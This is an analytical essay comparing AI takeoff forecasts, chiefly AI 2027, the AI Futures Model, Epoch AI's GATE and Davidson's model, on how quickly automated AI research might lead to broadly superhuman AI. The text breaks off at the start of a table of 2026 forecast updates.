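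Coding is evidence for both sides. In April 2026 the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, reported that coding agents had "exploded in usefulness and popularity". Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, had reached an annualized revenue of over $2.5 billion by early February, nine months after its release. That revenue comes from customers, so a tool that speeds up AI research was also automating work elsewhere in the economy. Erdil and Barnett expected this kind of broad deployment to be most profitable.

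Coding is also only part of AI research. Kokotajlo and Lifland, like Davidson, think coding is easier to automate than choosing experiments. It is easier because data is plentiful and results are easy to check, which also helps AI do the work of programmers in banks and hospitals. So AI could automate most coding everywhere while people still decide what AI companies should research. Early success at coding is weak evidence that the rest of AI research will be automated before other jobs.

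Erdil and Barnett rely heavily on the difference between doing all of a researcher's job and doing most of it. By the Full Takeoff Model's formula, an AI that did 80% of the work and kept pace with the people doing the rest would make research five times as fast, if nothing else held it back. AI might acquire general abilities last, but AI companies could be doing research much faster by then.

### What happens to the breadth gap?

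If Erdil and Barnett are right about abilities, the breadth gap almost disappears. The gap is one order of magnitude in the evenly spaced version of Davidson's schedule, where the last research task comes at 10³⁵ operations. If that task came at 10³⁵·⁷⁵ operations instead, the gap would be a quarter of an order of magnitude, and AI could do more than 90% of cognitive work before it could do all of AI research.

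AI research is a cognitive task, so AI can't automate all cognitive tasks before it automates AI research. It could, however, automate most other work first. A forecaster who expects this doesn't need to assume that research skill transfers to other skills, because the AI would already have most of them.

Erdil and Barnett describe a "general automation explosion" that would look very different from the takeoff in *AI 2027*. They expect AI to take over jobs over several years or even decades, mainly because companies build more computing power, with several waves of disruptive automation before explosive growth begins. Voters and governments would see large numbers of people lose their jobs, so public opinion would change before the most dramatic advances arrived. In a research-first takeoff, most people might notice very little until late.

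The two sides disagree more about how the world reaches the breadth gap than about its size. Erdil and Barnett expect it to be small because AI research requires nearly all the skills that other jobs do. Kokotajlo and Lifland think AI research would teach AI much of what other jobs require. If both sides are wrong about how general research ability is, a company could have excellent automated AI researchers that were no use as lawyers.

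### How does GATE represent this?

In March 2025, Epoch AI released the Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model (GATE), an economic model that leaves out research tasks altogether. Erdil and Barnett are among its six main contributors.

Like the Full Takeoff Model, GATE turns effective compute into a share of tasks. Nothing changes until effective compute reaches a starting level, and then the share rises in a straight line on a logarithmic scale:

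share = *f*₀ + (1 − *f*₀) × (log *C* − log *C*₀) / (log *T* − log *C*₀)

By default, 10% of tasks (*f*₀) are already automated at the starting level of effective compute (*C*₀), which is about 10³⁰·⁶ operations. Automating everything takes 10³⁶·⁵ operations (*T*), a figure from Cotra's Bio Anchors forecast. Each further order of magnitude in the effective compute behind the best AI system (*C*) therefore automates about 15% of tasks. Developers can also stretch a model's abilities by up to two and a half orders of magnitude by running it for longer.

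GATE's tasks include physical ones, so the model has no separate stage for automating cognitive work before full automation. When Epoch AI announced GATE, it acknowledged that AI would in practice need equipment such as robots, and that leaving this out leads to some unrealistic predictions.

GATE has no separate schedule for automating research. Software improves as people spend money on it, and the model doesn't track whether people or AI do the work. GATE also fixes the order in which AI automates tasks, although economic incentives can change the timing. It therefore can't show what would happen if AI companies automated their own research first. AI speeds up software progress only by making the economy richer, which leaves more money to invest.

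In *GATE*, the growth rate of software efficiency is proportional to *I*^λ / *S*^φ, where *I* is yearly spending on software research and *S* is the efficiency already reached. By default, λ is 0.14 and φ is 0.32. Doubling spending therefore speeds up progress by only about 10%, while each doubling of efficiency slows it by about 20%. Spending has to rise nearly fivefold each time efficiency doubles to keep software improving at the same rate.

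Much of this comes from an adjustment to the value for research labour. The modellers took a value of 0.4 from the history of Stockfish, a chess program, then multiplied it by 0.35 because research labour grows less than proportionally with spending. The adjustment makes sense while researchers are people in limited supply, but a company with automated researchers could buy more labour by buying chips. Without the adjustment, spending would have to rise by only about 74% to keep the pace through each doubling. Users can change the number, but it stays constant during a simulation, however many tasks AI has taken over.

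Kokotajlo and Lifland prefer Davidson's approach, in which better software directly supplies more researchers. They say that because investment drives software progress in GATE, its takeoff is less aggressive but its timelines are a little shorter. Their group's later *AI Futures Model* (AI Futures Project, 2025) describes both models as showing how automated AI research would shorten timelines. That description fits Davidson's model, but GATE does not include automated AI research.

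They also object to the limit on software. By default, GATE caps software efficiency at 10,000 times its 2025 level, compared with a trillion times in Davidson's model. The paper's explanation gives the default as 100,000, which is still far below Davidson's limit. Progress slows steadily as software approaches the limit, so with a cap of 10,000, it falls to half its initial speed after a hundredfold improvement.

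The cap determines whether better software alone could bring AI to full automation. GATE's largest training run starts at 5 × 10²⁵ operations, almost eleven orders of magnitude below *T*. With the default cap, software can supply four of those orders of magnitude and longer running times two and a half, so more than four must come from more and better chips. With Davidson's cap, software could in principle supply all of them.

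The evidence for the lower cap is weak. *GATE* gives three rough estimates of how much software could improve. Comparing image classifiers with a theoretical minimum suggests about ten orders of magnitude, and comparing Davidson's requirement for AGI with the human brain suggests about twelve. The third estimate assumes that algorithms, which have gained roughly four orders of magnitude since 2014, will more likely than not gain another four. The default is close to this third estimate, which seems more like a cautious guess about the next few years than an upper limit. But raising the cap wouldn't create an intelligence explosion by itself, because each doubling would still require much more money.

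The GATE paper gives no year for full automation because Epoch AI offers the model as a way to explore scenarios. Epoch AI said in its announcement that the economic gains arrive over roughly a decade as AI takes over more tasks. Those gains assume that a single planner decides all investment for the good of everyone. The model has no rival AI companies, so it leaves out the competition that Kokotajlo and Lifland expect will lead companies to automate AI research first.

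## How does the AI 2027 forecast get from a superhuman researcher to superintelligence?

Kokotajlo and Lifland expect AI companies to automate their own research first. In their April 2025 takeoff forecast, it takes about a year to get from an AI that can do all the coding in AI research to one that is far better than the best people at every cognitive task. Nearly all the steps in between concern only AI research. Other tasks come in at the end, where they assume that an AI superb at research would need to improve only a little more to become superb at everything.

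The *AI 2027* forecast has four milestones. It assumes the first arrives in March 2027, its date in the scenario, and forecasts the rest from there.

| Milestone | What the AI can do | Human-only years to the next milestone | Progress multiplier | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | All the coding in AI research, as well as the best human coder | 4 (with a 15% chance of 0) | 5 | March 2027 (assumed) |
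| Superhuman AI researcher (SAR) | The whole job of the best human AI researcher | 19 | 25 | July 2027 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR) | AI research, vastly better than the best human | 95 | 250 | November 2027 |
| Artificial superintelligence (ASI) | Every cognitive task, vastly better than the best human | — | 2,000 | April 2028 |

A superhuman coder works 30 times as fast as the company's best coder, and the company can run 30 times as many copies as it has human researchers using 5% of its computing power. A superhuman AI researcher (SAR) meets the same standard for all of AI research, including choosing experiments. Kokotajlo and Lifland define a superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR) as one that surpasses a leading AI company's best researcher by twice the gap in skill between that company's median and best researchers. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) surpasses the best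 human at every cognitive task by twice the gap between the median and best professionals in the whole field.

The forecast has no separate milestone or date for full cognitive automation, which AI has to reach by the time of ASI and probably reaches earlier.

For each step, Kokotajlo and Lifland first estimate how long a fixed number of human researchers would take with no help from AI and no increase in training compute. They then divide this human-only time by a progress multiplier, which measures how much faster AI software improves when AI helps. With a multiplier of 25, for example, a year of human progress takes about two weeks.

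### Where the human-only times come from

Kokotajlo and Lifland give a 15% chance that the first superhuman coder is already a superhuman AI researcher (SAR). They give a 25% chance that it lacks some skills that new training environments could teach with fairly little computing power, which would take about two years of human work. They give a 30% chance that the missing skills need much more computing power to train, which would take about five years of human work. The remaining 30% is for a gap that only new science can close, such as a way to learn from far less data, and they guess that this would also take about five years.

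The AI 2027 forecast models the step from a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) to a superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR) using a formula with diminishing returns, much like Davidson's. Each doubling of total research effort improves the AI's research ability by the same factor. The forecast estimates that AI will match the company's median researcher after about 10 years' worth of research at the 2025 pace, and that people would need another 5 years to reach a SAR, which multiplies total research by 1.5. The gap between a SAR and a SIAR is twice as large on the forecast's scale, so total research has to grow by a factor of 1.5 twice more, from 15 years' worth to about 34. That would take people another 19 years at the 2025 pace.

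They also asked professional forecasters from FutureSearch, a forecasting company, about these two steps. Three of them estimated the time from SAR to SIAR. Their combined median was 11.5 human-only years, less than Kokotajlo and Lifland's 19, but one calendar year, more than Kokotajlo and Lifland's 0.3. The FutureSearch forecasters evidently expected AI to speed up research much less. FutureSearch published no estimate for the step from SIAR to ASI, so the forecast contains no outside estimate for that step.

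### Where the multipliers come from

The multiplier of 5 for superhuman coders combines guesses about several benefits of cheap, fast coding, such as concentrating all the company's chips on its best project for a while. The same method gave 417 for a SAR, which Kokotajlo and Lifland thought was too high. They relied instead on two estimates from surveys of researchers, 24 and 26.

AI 2027 estimates the speedup from going beyond human ability using a survey of eight of its authors' friends, all current or former employees of OpenAI or Google DeepMind. The survey asked how much faster research would go if everyone at the company were as good as its best researcher instead of its median one. The median answer was about six times, including a factor of 3.25 from research taste, the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them. AI 2027 defines a superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR) as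 better than the best human by twice the gap between the best and median researchers. Since 3.25 squared is about 10, the forecast raises the multiplier from 25 to 250.

AI 2027 then estimates that artificial superintelligence is about 1.25 further jumps away, where one jump is the distance from a superhuman AI researcher to a superintelligent one. At ten times per jump, the AI R&D progress multiplier would rise about eighteenfold, to more than 4,000. The forecast reduces this to an eightfold rise, to 2,000, to account for an expected fall in returns to research.

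The highest multipliers are therefore extrapolated from eight people's opinions of their colleagues. Kokotajlo and Lifland argue that research taste shows no sign of levelling off near the top of the human range, so they see no reason for AI to stop there. But they say they are very uncertain how high the multiplier could go.

### Half a jump to everything else

The step from SIAR to ASI has two parts. One is to get further ahead of people. Both SIAR and ASI must exceed the best human by twice the gap between the median and the best, but that gap is larger for ASI because skill varies more across a whole field than within one leading company. Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that this part takes a bit less than one jump.

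The other part is breadth, which means being this good at every cognitive task, not only AI research. AI 2027 puts this at about half a jump because it assumes spillover, meaning that "lots of these skills will transfer to other domains" once an AI is extremely good at AI research, especially if its developers train it in "environments designed for teaching general skills".

A full jump is twice the gap between a company's median researcher and its best one, so half a jump equals that gap. An AI that is vastly better than anyone at AI research, but not yet at law or medicine, needs to improve by about as much as separates a typical OpenAI researcher from the company's best to become vastly better than any lawyer or doctor too.

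The forecast therefore treats closing the breadth gap as moving further along the same capability scale. Kokotajlo and Lifland include the half jump when they estimate the research multiplier for ASI, so any improvement that makes the AI better at law also makes it better at AI research. Davidson's single scale of effective compute has the same effect, but he places tasks at different points along it, while AI 2027 uses one number for every task outside AI research.

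The two parts add up to 1.25 jumps, which Kokotajlo and Lifland raised to a median of 1.5, with an 80% interval from 0.3 to 7.5. They say this is because they expect *r*, the returns to research, to increase. They probably meant "decrease", since a higher *r* would shorten the step and they predict elsewhere that *r* will fall.

If *J* is the number of jumps, their formula for the human-only time works out at roughly

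years = 34 × (2.27^*J* − 1)

where 34 is the years' worth of research behind the SIAR and 2.27 is the factor by which total research has to grow per jump. For 1.5 jumps, this gives about 82 years. Their published median is 95, because they drew the inputs from ranges instead of using single values. The 80% interval runs from 2.4 years to 1,000,000, and they say themselves that the upper end is probably too high.

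### From 95 years to two months

The multiplier rises from 250 to 2,000 during this step. A simple average of the two is their geometric mean (the square root of their product), about 700. Dividing 95 years by 700 gives about 0.13 years, or seven weeks.

Kokotajlo and Lifland's simulation gives 0.16 years, about two months. They made the multiplier grow exponentially, so the AI spends more of its time near the slower end, and the calculation becomes

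95 × (1/250 − 1/2,000) / ln 8 ≈ 0.16

Because of these divisions, the forecast changes surprisingly little when the human-only time changes. The table shows how long the last step would take if that time were much longer, or if both multipliers were a tenth as large.

| Human-only time | Multipliers of 250 and 2,000 | Multipliers of 25 and 200 |
|---|---|---|
| 95 years | 0.13 years | 1.3 years |
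| 950 years | 1.3 years | 13 years |
| 9,500 years | 13 years | 130 years |

Someone who thinks the last step is ten times as hard as the forecast assumes, but accepts its multipliers, should still expect superintelligence a little more than a year after the SIAR. Kokotajlo and Lifland say they didn't have time to model uncertainty about the multipliers. Modeling it would widen their simulated 80% interval for this step, which already runs from 0.01 to more than 100 years.

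The half jump for breadth matters even less. The formula gives about 61 human-only years with the original 1.25 jumps and about 29 without the half jump. Breadth therefore accounts for about 32 years, or about 17 days at a multiplier of 700. To add a year, the breadth gap would have to be about three full jumps, six times its original size.

In this forecast, the time to superintelligence depends much more on the returns to research, *r*, than on spillover. Kokotajlo and Lifland's figures imply an *r* of about 4, but they report that Davidson's best guess was 2 in 2022 and 1.2 by 2025. If the rest of their method stays the same, an *r* of 2 gives about 1,100 human-only years for the last step, or 1.6 years of calendar time. An *r* of 1.2 gives about 31,000 human-only years, or more than 40 years of calendar time, and the earlier steps would take longer too.

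### What supports the half jump?

Kokotajlo and Lifland cite no measurement for the step from a superhuman researcher to superintelligence. In December 2025 they added a disclaimer that the forecast relies substantially on intuitive judgement, because there isn't enough evidence to extrapolate conclusively.

In *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, Steve Newman, who writes the blog Second Thoughts, singled out the half-jump passage. He called the forecast the best-researched argument for short timelines, but pointed out that it chains one guess to the next, so its result deserves much less confidence than any single step. A commenter on the post found the claim about transfer "under-argued" for something so important to the conclusion.

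Lifland replied with two arguments, which Newman reports in *Updates from Comments on "AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law"*. The first is that an AI that can pursue long research projects in many different situations must have learned to plan, notice mistakes and change course, and those skills should carry over to other work. The second is that once AI learns from less data than people need, it can quickly pick up the knowledge a new task requires. Lifland agreed that the forecast hadn't justified the step thoroughly, and said the team hadn't got around to it.

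The argument about planning is plausible, and Erdil and Barnett make a similar point about how general research ability is. The argument about data depends on data-efficient learning, which a SAR might not have. Kokotajlo and Lifland mention it as an ability that a research scientist may need and a coder may not, but only in the 30% case where reaching a SAR takes new science. In the other cases, the forecast gives no particular reason to expect a SAR to have it.

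The "environments designed for teaching general skills" don't obviously exist either. Companies currently train AI on one kind of work at a time. An essay from the Dwarkesh Podcast describes job adverts for specialists who turn old documents into polished Word files and for lawyers who write realistic merger paperwork. It estimates that teaching each skill takes at least hundreds of human experts. If AI learns law this way, closing the breadth gap would take thousands of small projects.

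Some of what AI learns this way does transfer, though. Surge AI, which sells training data, trained a model on office tasks that involved no coding, and the model's score on SWE-Bench Pro, a software engineering test, rose by 5.8 percentage points. The company thinks the model learned to set the right goals, stick to them and keep checking its understanding of the situation. But Surge AI has a financial interest in this result, and the transfer went from office work to coding, while the forecast needs the opposite. The company has also warned that training can produce gains that don't transfer at all, because a model may learn the quirks of its training environment instead of the skill.

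### Can a multiplier speed up practice?

Dividing by 700 makes sense if automated researchers can speed up the remaining work. Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, argues that they can't speed up most of it. He thinks AI gets good at whatever it has the chance to practise, and that for most jobs AI companies have descriptions of the work but no record of anybody doing it. Coding is an exception because the code is itself the work. He suggests that most other jobs are now roughly where AI coding would be if the internet had never existed.

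Reed also rejects Lifland's argument about data efficiency, because learning a thousand times more efficiently doesn't help if there is no relevant data. He doesn't think automated researchers could simulate the missing data either, because they couldn't tell whether a simulated customer or voter behaved like a real one. For example, human maintainers of software projects would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on a well-known coding test. Reed admits that he often makes his claims flippantly, and he doesn't try to measure how much practice an AI would need.

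In *When Decades Become Days*, Newman gives an example from self-driving cars, which Waymo has been working on for about 20 years. In 2024, Waymo rented a parking lot next to two apartment buildings in San Francisco. When idle cars crowded into the lot in the middle of the night, they honked at one another, a situation that apparently nobody had thought to simulate.

People learn jobs that aren't documented by doing them, and an AI that learned as well as a person could do the same. But it could learn only as fast as clients replied and contracts expired. If it took two years of work with real clients to turn a superb researcher into a superb lawyer, manager and diplomat, the last step to superintelligence would take at least two years, however large the research multiplier was.

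Kokotajlo and Lifland define the multiplier as the speedup in improving AI's ability at AI research. It isn't meant to cover data collection, which Lifland told Newman "feels like it should be treated separately". So when they divide the breadth half-jump by the multiplier, they assume that broader skills come from better algorithms and that a lack of data won't slow progress.

Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* gives a different order. It predicts that AI will improve very rapidly at AI research inside a data centre, while its ability at economic tasks far removed from that research may rise much more slowly. Firms would then deploy AI widely, and it would become expert in thousands of fields by learning from data in each of them.

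The best reply to Reed is probably that companies already sell AI to law firms and banks, so much of the practice could happen before anybody builds a SIAR. That would shorten the last step, but it would also mean that AI gained its breadth from serving customers, not from research skill.

### How broad is a superhuman researcher?

Newman's main objection was based on Amdahl's law, which says that the part of a process nobody can speed up limits the speed of the whole. Suppose AI is vastly superhuman at 190 of the 200 activities in AI research, and the other ten make up 1% of the work. If AI doesn't help with those ten, research can go at most 100 times as fast, far short of the forecast's 2,000.

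Kokotajlo and Lifland had already answered a version of this by arguing that better experiments would speed up progress even if each one took as long to run as before. Newman replied that choosing experiments well is an advanced skill that AI will probably acquire late, and that not every bottleneck has a similar workaround.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, pointed out that a SAR is by definition at least as good as the best human researchers overall, so it can't be useless at ten important activities. It also works 30 times as fast, which speeds up even the activities where it's no better than a person. He thought a SAR would probably have to compete with the best human experts at basically everything except vision. Newman withdrew the objection, although he still found the highest multipliers hard to believe.

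Greenblatt's reading almost removes the breadth gap, because a SAR would already be close to full cognitive automation. But Newman noticed that it makes the SAR harder to build, since someone would have to create an AI that is close to superhuman at everything without a superhuman AI researcher to help. Lifland's own argument moves this difficulty to an even earlier stage. He expects months-long coding projects to need much the same vague judgement as other work, and Newman took this to mean that even a superhuman coder would be close to AGI.

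Whether the half jump and the early dates are plausible depends on how many skills a SAR needs. If research takes nearly every skill, half a jump may be more than enough, but the forecast then assumes that something close to AGI arrives in March 2027. If a SAR can be a narrow specialist, an early date is easier to believe, but half a jump is much harder to justify.

Greenblatt thought the multipliers were too high and the human-only times somewhat too long. On balance, he expected a somewhat slower takeoff than Kokotajlo and Lifland did, and saw a substantial chance of a much slower one.

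### The dates, and how they have held up

In the *AI 2027* scenario, ASI arrives in December 2027, four months before the forecast's median of April 2028. Kokotajlo and Lifland kept adjusting their estimates after they had settled the plot, and they consider the scenario's dates nearly as plausible as their medians. According to an author's reply in *Comments on AI 2027*, the team originally chose 2027 for the superhuman coder because it was Kokotajlo's median when the project began.

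Adding up the median lengths of the three steps, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.16 years, also gives December 2027. The median for the whole sequence is later because each step can be at most a few months shorter than its median but decades longer, and a long delay at any step delays ASI. The 80% interval for ASI runs from June 2027 to after 2100.

In February 2026, AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* compared the forecast's predictions for 2025 with what had happened. Progress on quantitative measures had been about 65% as fast as predicted. At that rate, the takeoff from superhuman coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. After allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff, the group changed this to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

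AI's contribution to AI research was one of the areas that lagged, mostly because the group had overestimated how much AI was helping at the start of 2025. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, had since found in a randomised trial that open-source developers took longer on their tasks when they could use AI tools. The team commented that the grade is arguably too harsh, because AI's help grew a lot during 2025 from a lower starting point. Half a year after the grading, Anthropic reported that its AI systems led 26% of its research, so this measure may have caught up somewhat.

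By contrast, OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion in the scenario. In 2025, at least, AI revenue grew on schedule while AI's help with AI research fell behind, which fits Erdil and Barnett's view of which comes first better than Kokotajlo and Lifland's. But one year of one company's sales is weak evidence, and much of that revenue comes from people who use AI as an assistant without automating anything.

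The grades only cover events before the first milestone, so they can't be used to test the half jump. By the time of the grading, Kokotajlo expected full automation of coding in 2029 and superintelligence about a year later. Lifland expected full automation of coding in the early 2030s and superintelligence about two years later. Both had also switched to the AI Futures Model, which the group published in December 2025 to replace this forecast.

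## How does the AI Futures Model turn research skill into general skill?

Kokotajlo, Lifland, Brendan Halstead and Alex Kastner released the AI Futures Model through the AI Futures Project in December 2025. It replaces the chain of milestones in *AI 2027* with a continuous simulation of one leading AI company. Nearly all its equations concern coding and research, and general skill comes in near the end. The model counts an AI as good at everything once it has passed the best human researcher by a set distance on a scale of research skill.

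### Coding, taste and self-improvement

The first stage ends with an automated coder, an AI that can replace the company's whole coding staff. The authors estimated how much effective compute this takes by extrapolating METR's measurements of time horizons. A time horizon is the length of the tasks an AI can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long they take a skilled person. Kokotajlo originally guessed that an automated coder would need to succeed 80% of the time at coding tasks that take a person three years.

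The second stage runs from the automated coder to the superhuman AI researcher (SAR). An automated coder carries out experiments quickly, but the company still needs research taste to decide which ones to run. The model treats coding and taste as the only two skills in AI research, so humans have nothing more to contribute to it once an AI's taste matches that of the best human researcher.

In the third stage, AI does all the research and improves itself. The superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR) and artificial superintelligence (ASI) mean roughly what they do in *AI 2027*. The model adds a milestone between the SAR and ASI that *AI 2027* lacked, top-human-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI), which is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

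### The research loop

The loop starts with effective compute, *E* = *C* × *S*, where *C* is training compute and *S* is software efficiency.

An AI's research taste (*T*) depends on its effective compute. In the settings that Lifland chose in December, a human researcher at the 99.9th percentile, about 3.1 standard deviations above the median, gets 3.7 times as much value from each experiment as the median researcher. An AI gains a fixed number of standard deviations (*k*) with every tenfold increase in effective compute. If *z* is its distance from the median researcher,

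*T* = 3.7^(*z*/3.1), where *z* = *k* × log *E* + a constant

Research effort (*R*) is taste multiplied by the number of experiments the company gets through (*X*). Effort then improves the software, with diminishing returns:

*R* = *T* × *X*

growth rate of *S* = *R* / *S*^β

The number of experiments a company can run depends on chips and on human or AI coders. The model's elasticity of substitution between coders and chips is about 0.87, somewhat higher than the 0.7 that Erdil and Barnett borrowed from manufacturing but still below 1. AI coders therefore help a lot at first, until the company runs short of chips for all the experiments they could code. It is very uncertain when that happens, and the model's 90% interval for how much faster research would go with unlimited coding is 2 to about 200 times.

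Better taste makes each experiment more valuable, so it can keep speeding up research on the same chips. In the AI Futures Model, a "taste-only singularity" is the case in which better taste alone makes each doubling of AI's abilities faster than the last. Whether this happens depends on β, which measures how quickly further improvements get harder to find, and *m*, the number of times taste doubles when effective compute doubles. With chips and coding held fixed, the growth rate of software (*S*) is proportional to *S*^(*m* − β), so progress accelerates if *m* is larger than β.

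In Lifland's median settings, *m* is 0.248 and β is 0.315. Doubling software efficiency makes taste 19% better but makes further progress 24% harder, so each doubling of taste takes about 20% longer than the one before. In *AI 2027*, each doubling of research speed took about 30% less time than the last. But Lifland uses ranges for his settings, and the doublings get faster in 38% of his simulations. In 17%, they speed up at least as sharply as in *AI 2027*.

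Most of the difference from the earlier forecast comes from how fast research taste improves. There was no good record of AI's research taste, so the AI Futures Model estimates its rate of improvement from how quickly AI passed through the human range on measures of various other skills. It then uses research taste to estimate when other skills will arrive. If research taste develops unusually slowly or quickly, both estimates will be wrong.

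### From research taste to remote jobs

The AI Futures Model counts a system as TED-AI if it could fully automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States after being dropped into the present day with the resources of a large technology company and three months to prepare. It doesn't have to automate them all at once, but it has to be able to automate any 10% of them with half of the country's AI chips.

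This is a demanding and fairly clear test, but the model can't apply it because it doesn't represent jobs. Instead, a parameter sets how many "median-to-top-human jumps" above the SAR an AI needs to reach TED-AI. A jump is the distance in research taste between the median researcher and the best one. Jumps in *AI 2027* are twice as long, so that forecast's allowance for breadth, half a jump, would be one jump here. Anyone can change the number on the model's website. The announcement calls the translation from research ability to general ability "very rough" and doesn't argue for it.

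Under Lifland's December settings, one jump makes taste 3.7 times as good, which requires about 7.6 doublings of effective compute, or roughly a 200-fold increase. In the model, effective compute increased 10,000-fold between OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-5, which came out 29 months apart. At that pace, one jump would take about 17 months. Two jumps, the distance from the SAR to the SIAR, would take about 15 doublings, compared with about 13 between GPT-4 and GPT-5.

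Even one jump is wider than the breadth gap of one order of magnitude in the evenly spaced version of Davidson's schedule, although the two scales aren't strictly comparable. But an AI also becomes a better researcher with each jump, and after two jumps each of its experiments is worth about 14 times as much as one by the best human researcher. So a sceptic who sets TED-AI very far away also assumes that a researcher much better than any human will be working on the problem for most of the distance. Like the earlier forecast, the model has no setting for an AI that improves at other jobs without improving at research.

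In April 2026, a reader asked in the comments on *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) whether "virtually all cognitive tasks" included visual and spatial ones, such as those of a mechanical engineer. One of the authors said it did. The reader then asked whether the author really saw a 50% chance that by July 2029 AI could design a complex machine with hundreds of parts, or a robot that would win a university competition if people did the physical work. He said yes. The forecast for that date uses no measurements of mechanical design or of any other job outside AI companies.

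### Is taste a general ability?

Several people have doubted that research taste is a form of general intelligence, and if it isn't, the model's translation of research skill into general skill is harder to accept. A commenter on the announcement argued that taste is a feel for which experiments are informative, that researchers can only get it from experiments, directly or through textbooks and colleagues, and that it goes out of date as the field moves on. On this account, studying a million training runs would give an AI excellent taste in training runs but no particular feel for unrelated work such as contract law.

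Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher who summarised the model's equations, raised a different doubt. The scale is based on differences between human researchers, but TED-AI lies beyond the best of them. Kwa had no idea whether somebody nine standard deviations above the median would find ideas 50 times as good, as the formula implies. The authors replied that a survey of 12 people suggested that taste rises steadily up to the top of the human range, a result they advised taking "with a huge grain of salt". They added that the full model slows the growth of taste as it nears a limit. Neither point is evidence about taste beyond the human range, where TED-AI lies.

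Greenblatt thinks full automation of AI research probably comes before TED-AI, and that TED-AI may need substantially more capability because it requires fixing every weakness AI has compared with people. That includes vision, the one skill he thought a SAR might lack. A SAR could make up for poor vision with speed and good judgement, because only its total research output matters, but an AI that has to replace radiologists and mechanical engineers can't. The breadth gap could therefore be large even if the SAR is already general in most respects, because the last few weaknesses might be the hardest to remove.

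Kokotajlo expects automated researchers to overcome the limitations of current AI. He considers two limitations especially plausible: current AI doesn't keep learning on the job, and it needs far more data than people do. But he doubts that either has to be solved before AI can speed up research dramatically. He thinks much larger versions of current systems, trained on longer and far more varied tasks, might automate all or almost all of AI research. A company could pool what its many deployed copies learn and retrain often, which might make up for the missing abilities. Once research has sped up, he expects breakthroughs that provide those abilities to follow soon.

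This argument doesn't require research skill to carry over to other tasks, and neither does Chalmers's point that a system can build another with an ability it lacks. That makes it a better argument for spillover than the one in the earlier forecast. Learning from less data is an AI research problem, and better vision probably is too. But the argument is weaker for jobs where, as Reed objected, AI companies have no record of the work.

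### The model's takeoff and its authors' takeoff

Kwa found that the time from the automated coder to ASI depends most on how fast taste improves with effective compute. Several other settings can make it longer than six and a half years, including the number of jumps to TED-AI, the difference between median and top researchers, the taste an automated coder starts with, and how much research slows when a company has fewer chips for experiments.

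The number of jumps matters so much because later jumps take longer than earlier ones in Lifland's median settings. If only taste were improving, each jump would take about 40% longer than the one before. At the rate of acceleration in *AI 2027*, each jump would take about half as long as the one before, so extra jumps would add little time. In the simulation, jump times grow or shrink less than this because the company also keeps buying chips.

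Neither Lifland nor Kokotajlo takes the model's output as his own forecast. Lifland changed the model's estimate of the time from the automated coder to ASI.

| Automated coder to ASI | Model with Lifland's settings | Lifland's own forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 1 year | 26% | 30% |
| Less than 3 years | 43% | 60% |
| Median | about 5 years | about 2 years |

Kokotajlo's own median was about a year and a half. He trusted the model's account of takeoff less than its forecast of when takeoff begins, and he expected arguments about how to model takeoff to matter more over the following year than new evidence.

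Lifland expects a faster takeoff than the model predicts, mainly because it leaves out AI's effect on chip design, chip production and the wider economy. In AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026), he put the automated coder about a year and a half later than the model did, and TED-AI about a year and a half earlier. This shortens the time between the two by about three years, a larger change than most of the parameters could justify on their own.

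Lifland's adjustment assumes that AI will speed up chip production and the wider economy before TED-AI arrives. For that to happen, AI has to do useful work in factories, supply chains and engineering firms well before it can do nearly every remote job. This is plausible, and Erdil and Barnett would agree. But the model doesn't include any of that work, so Lifland has in effect added a second route to general skill by hand.

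Lifland also adjusts in the other direction, moving his date for the automated coder slightly later, partly because data might slow progress. The model implicitly assumes that data improves in proportion to algorithms. This concern is stronger for the step from the SAR to TED-AI, because data on most other jobs is scarcer.

The group also has a cruder method, which extrapolates AI revenue instead of modelling research skill. In late 2025, the leading AI companies had revenue of about $20 billion a year, growing about fourfold annually. If that continued, revenue would reach $100 trillion, roughly the size of the world economy, around the end of 2031. The group admits there is "something silly" about this, since every earlier fast-growing technology sector has levelled off. Kokotajlo still gives it some weight, as a decent proxy for AI that can do almost everything. Customers only pay for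 work that AI can do for them, so the method at least measures how broad AI's abilities are, which the main model doesn't.

### A model that stops at research

Kwa also built a simpler alternative, with 8 parameters instead of 33, which he described in February 2026 in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*. He objected that the AI Futures Model is extremely sensitive to how it extrapolates time horizons. Changing one setting, which controls whether each doubling of the horizon is easier than the last, could move the predicted arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049.

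His model measures automation with one quantity, the share of AI research tasks (*f*) that AI can do. This share rises along an S-shaped curve as effective compute grows, approaching 100% but never reaching it. As in Davidson's model, people move to the remaining tasks, so at 99% automation each of those gets 100 times as much human labour. The formula raises labour to a power of between about 0.1 and 0.35, so 99% automation by itself speeds up research only about 1.6 to 5 times. Growth in computing power raises research output more than growth in labour does. With both, research output in most simulations is 300 to 3,000 times higher by 2035.

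Kwa says his model is meant to forecast when AI will automate research, not to forecast takeoff. The model doesn't separate research taste from coding, so it can't represent the extra acceleration that an AI with superhuman taste might produce. He writes that takeoff could be faster than the model predicts if such taste made AI development vastly more efficient.

The restriction also means that the model stops before the breadth gap begins, so it needs no jumps to TED-AI. Kwa calls the result "clearly transformative AI", but this is his judgement about what so much research would lead to, and no equation in the model supports it. *METR's* median of 2032 can support claims about research automation without any assumption about lawyers or engineers. Using it to date full cognitive automation would require adding that assumption from outside the model.

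### The 2026 updates

The group has revised its forecasts twice since January. In April, METR's newer measurements and the performance of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 convinced the group that coding ability was growing faster than it had thought. Kokotajlo lowered his estimate of the time horizon an automated coder needs from three years to one. The group's median dates moved as follows, with the April dates for TED-AI calculated from a reported shift of about a year and a half.

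| Median forecast | January 2026 | April 2026 |
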